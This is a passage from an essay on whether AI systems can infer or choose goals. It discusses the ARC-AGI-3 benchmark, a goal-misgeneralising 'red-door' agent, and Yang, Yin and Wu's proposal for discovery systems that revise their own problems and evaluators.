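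The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of reasoning on unfamiliar tasks, released *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026. The test requires players to do some of the work on Roitblat's list. They explore simple games one move at a time and have to work out the rules and what counts as winning by trying things. People can solve every game. The score also depends on how many moves a player needs compared with people.

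The leading AI models scored below 1% when the test came out, but that doesn't show what later models can do. Any system that does well on these games does so without being told the rules or the goal.

### Hidden goals and new ones

A player of ARC-AGI-3 discovers a goal that the game's designer has already set. Suppose a game shows a key, a door and some coloured tiles. The player may guess that the aim is to collect tiles, find that nothing happens, and then see the level end when the key reaches the door. Because the designer had already decided how the level is won, the player's first guess was a factual mistake, like a wrong guess about the weight of a stone.

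Such a game also partly answers Meno's question about how to recognise what one is looking for. The solver starts without a test for the solution, but the game has one and applies it. The solver can therefore search for the goal by treating guesses about it as states and using the game's responses as evidence. This extends the search model further than the chess example did, because there the solver had to know what checkmate was.

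Nobody designed Nora's free evening with a goal for her to discover. If she guesses that she wants to laugh and goes to the comedy, nothing outside her signals that the evening is complete. She may come home amused and still wonder whether she should have cooked for Tom. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore good evidence that a system can infer goals from feedback, but much weaker evidence that it can work out what a vague goal should mean when no correct answer has been set in advance.

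The red-door example complicates this distinction. The agent that learned to seek red things acquired a goal its programmers hadn't intended, so in one sense the goal was new. But two goals fitted the training equally well, and the agent acquired one of them without considering what was worth seeking. People can pick up goals this way too, from habit or imitation. The architect and Nora can also give reasons for changing a goal and judge whether those reasons are good.

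### Choosing what to investigate

Scientific research would be a better test than a game, since nobody has fixed in advance which questions are worth asking. Yang, Yin and Wu (2026), in *Discovery Foundation Models*, describe an ordinary task for an AI as a list of five things:

Q = (P, R, G, T, V).

P is the problem, R the representation, G the objective, T the tools, and V the evaluator that decides whether an answer is acceptable. They write that in most current systems, people supply all of these and the model searches within them.

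A better search can't find an answer that is missing from the list of options it searches. Suppose a chemist wants to know why a drug works in some patients and fails in others, and her records cover their age and weight but not their diet. If diet is the cause, a program that tests every combination of age and weight will never find it, however fast it runs. Yang and colleagues give several general cases of this kind. Two explanations may predict the same measurements, so the researcher needs a different measurement rather than a third explanation. Or a result may disappear when someone divides the data differently, which suggests that the problem lies in the evaluator.

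Yang and colleagues propose systems that could also revise the problem, the representation and the way of checking answers, guided by evidence from an outside world they can't rewrite. Such a system would choose a worthwhile unknown, turn it into a testable problem, construct variables, form rival explanations, design experiments, revise whichever part the results call into question, and get better at all this from one project to the next. Their practical example is GALILEO, a therapy-discovery system in which laboratory results changed later choices of targets, tests and molecules. They rightly keep its results separate from their claim about general systems, because the purpose of finding therapies was set from the start.

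The proposal clearly describes what AI systems would have to do to take over framing, but it isn't evidence that they can. It also leaves open one of the hardest questions, which is how a system looking for "valuable unknowns" should judge which unknowns are valuable. Cox's definition of a problem left a similar gap with the word "significant". If people supply the standard of value, the system is working toward their goal at a higher level. To revise that standard as well, the system would need something else to judge the revision by, as the architect did.

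There is little direct evidence on whether AI systems can choose good research questions. Yang and colleagues cite evaluations in which AI agents completed long research workflows but did not reliably combine evidence or revise their ideas after a refutation. An agent that did both well might still depend on people for its questions. To test whether a system can choose good questions, researchers could mix questions it picked with questions people picked. Some years later, experts who don't know which are which could judge which were worth the effort.
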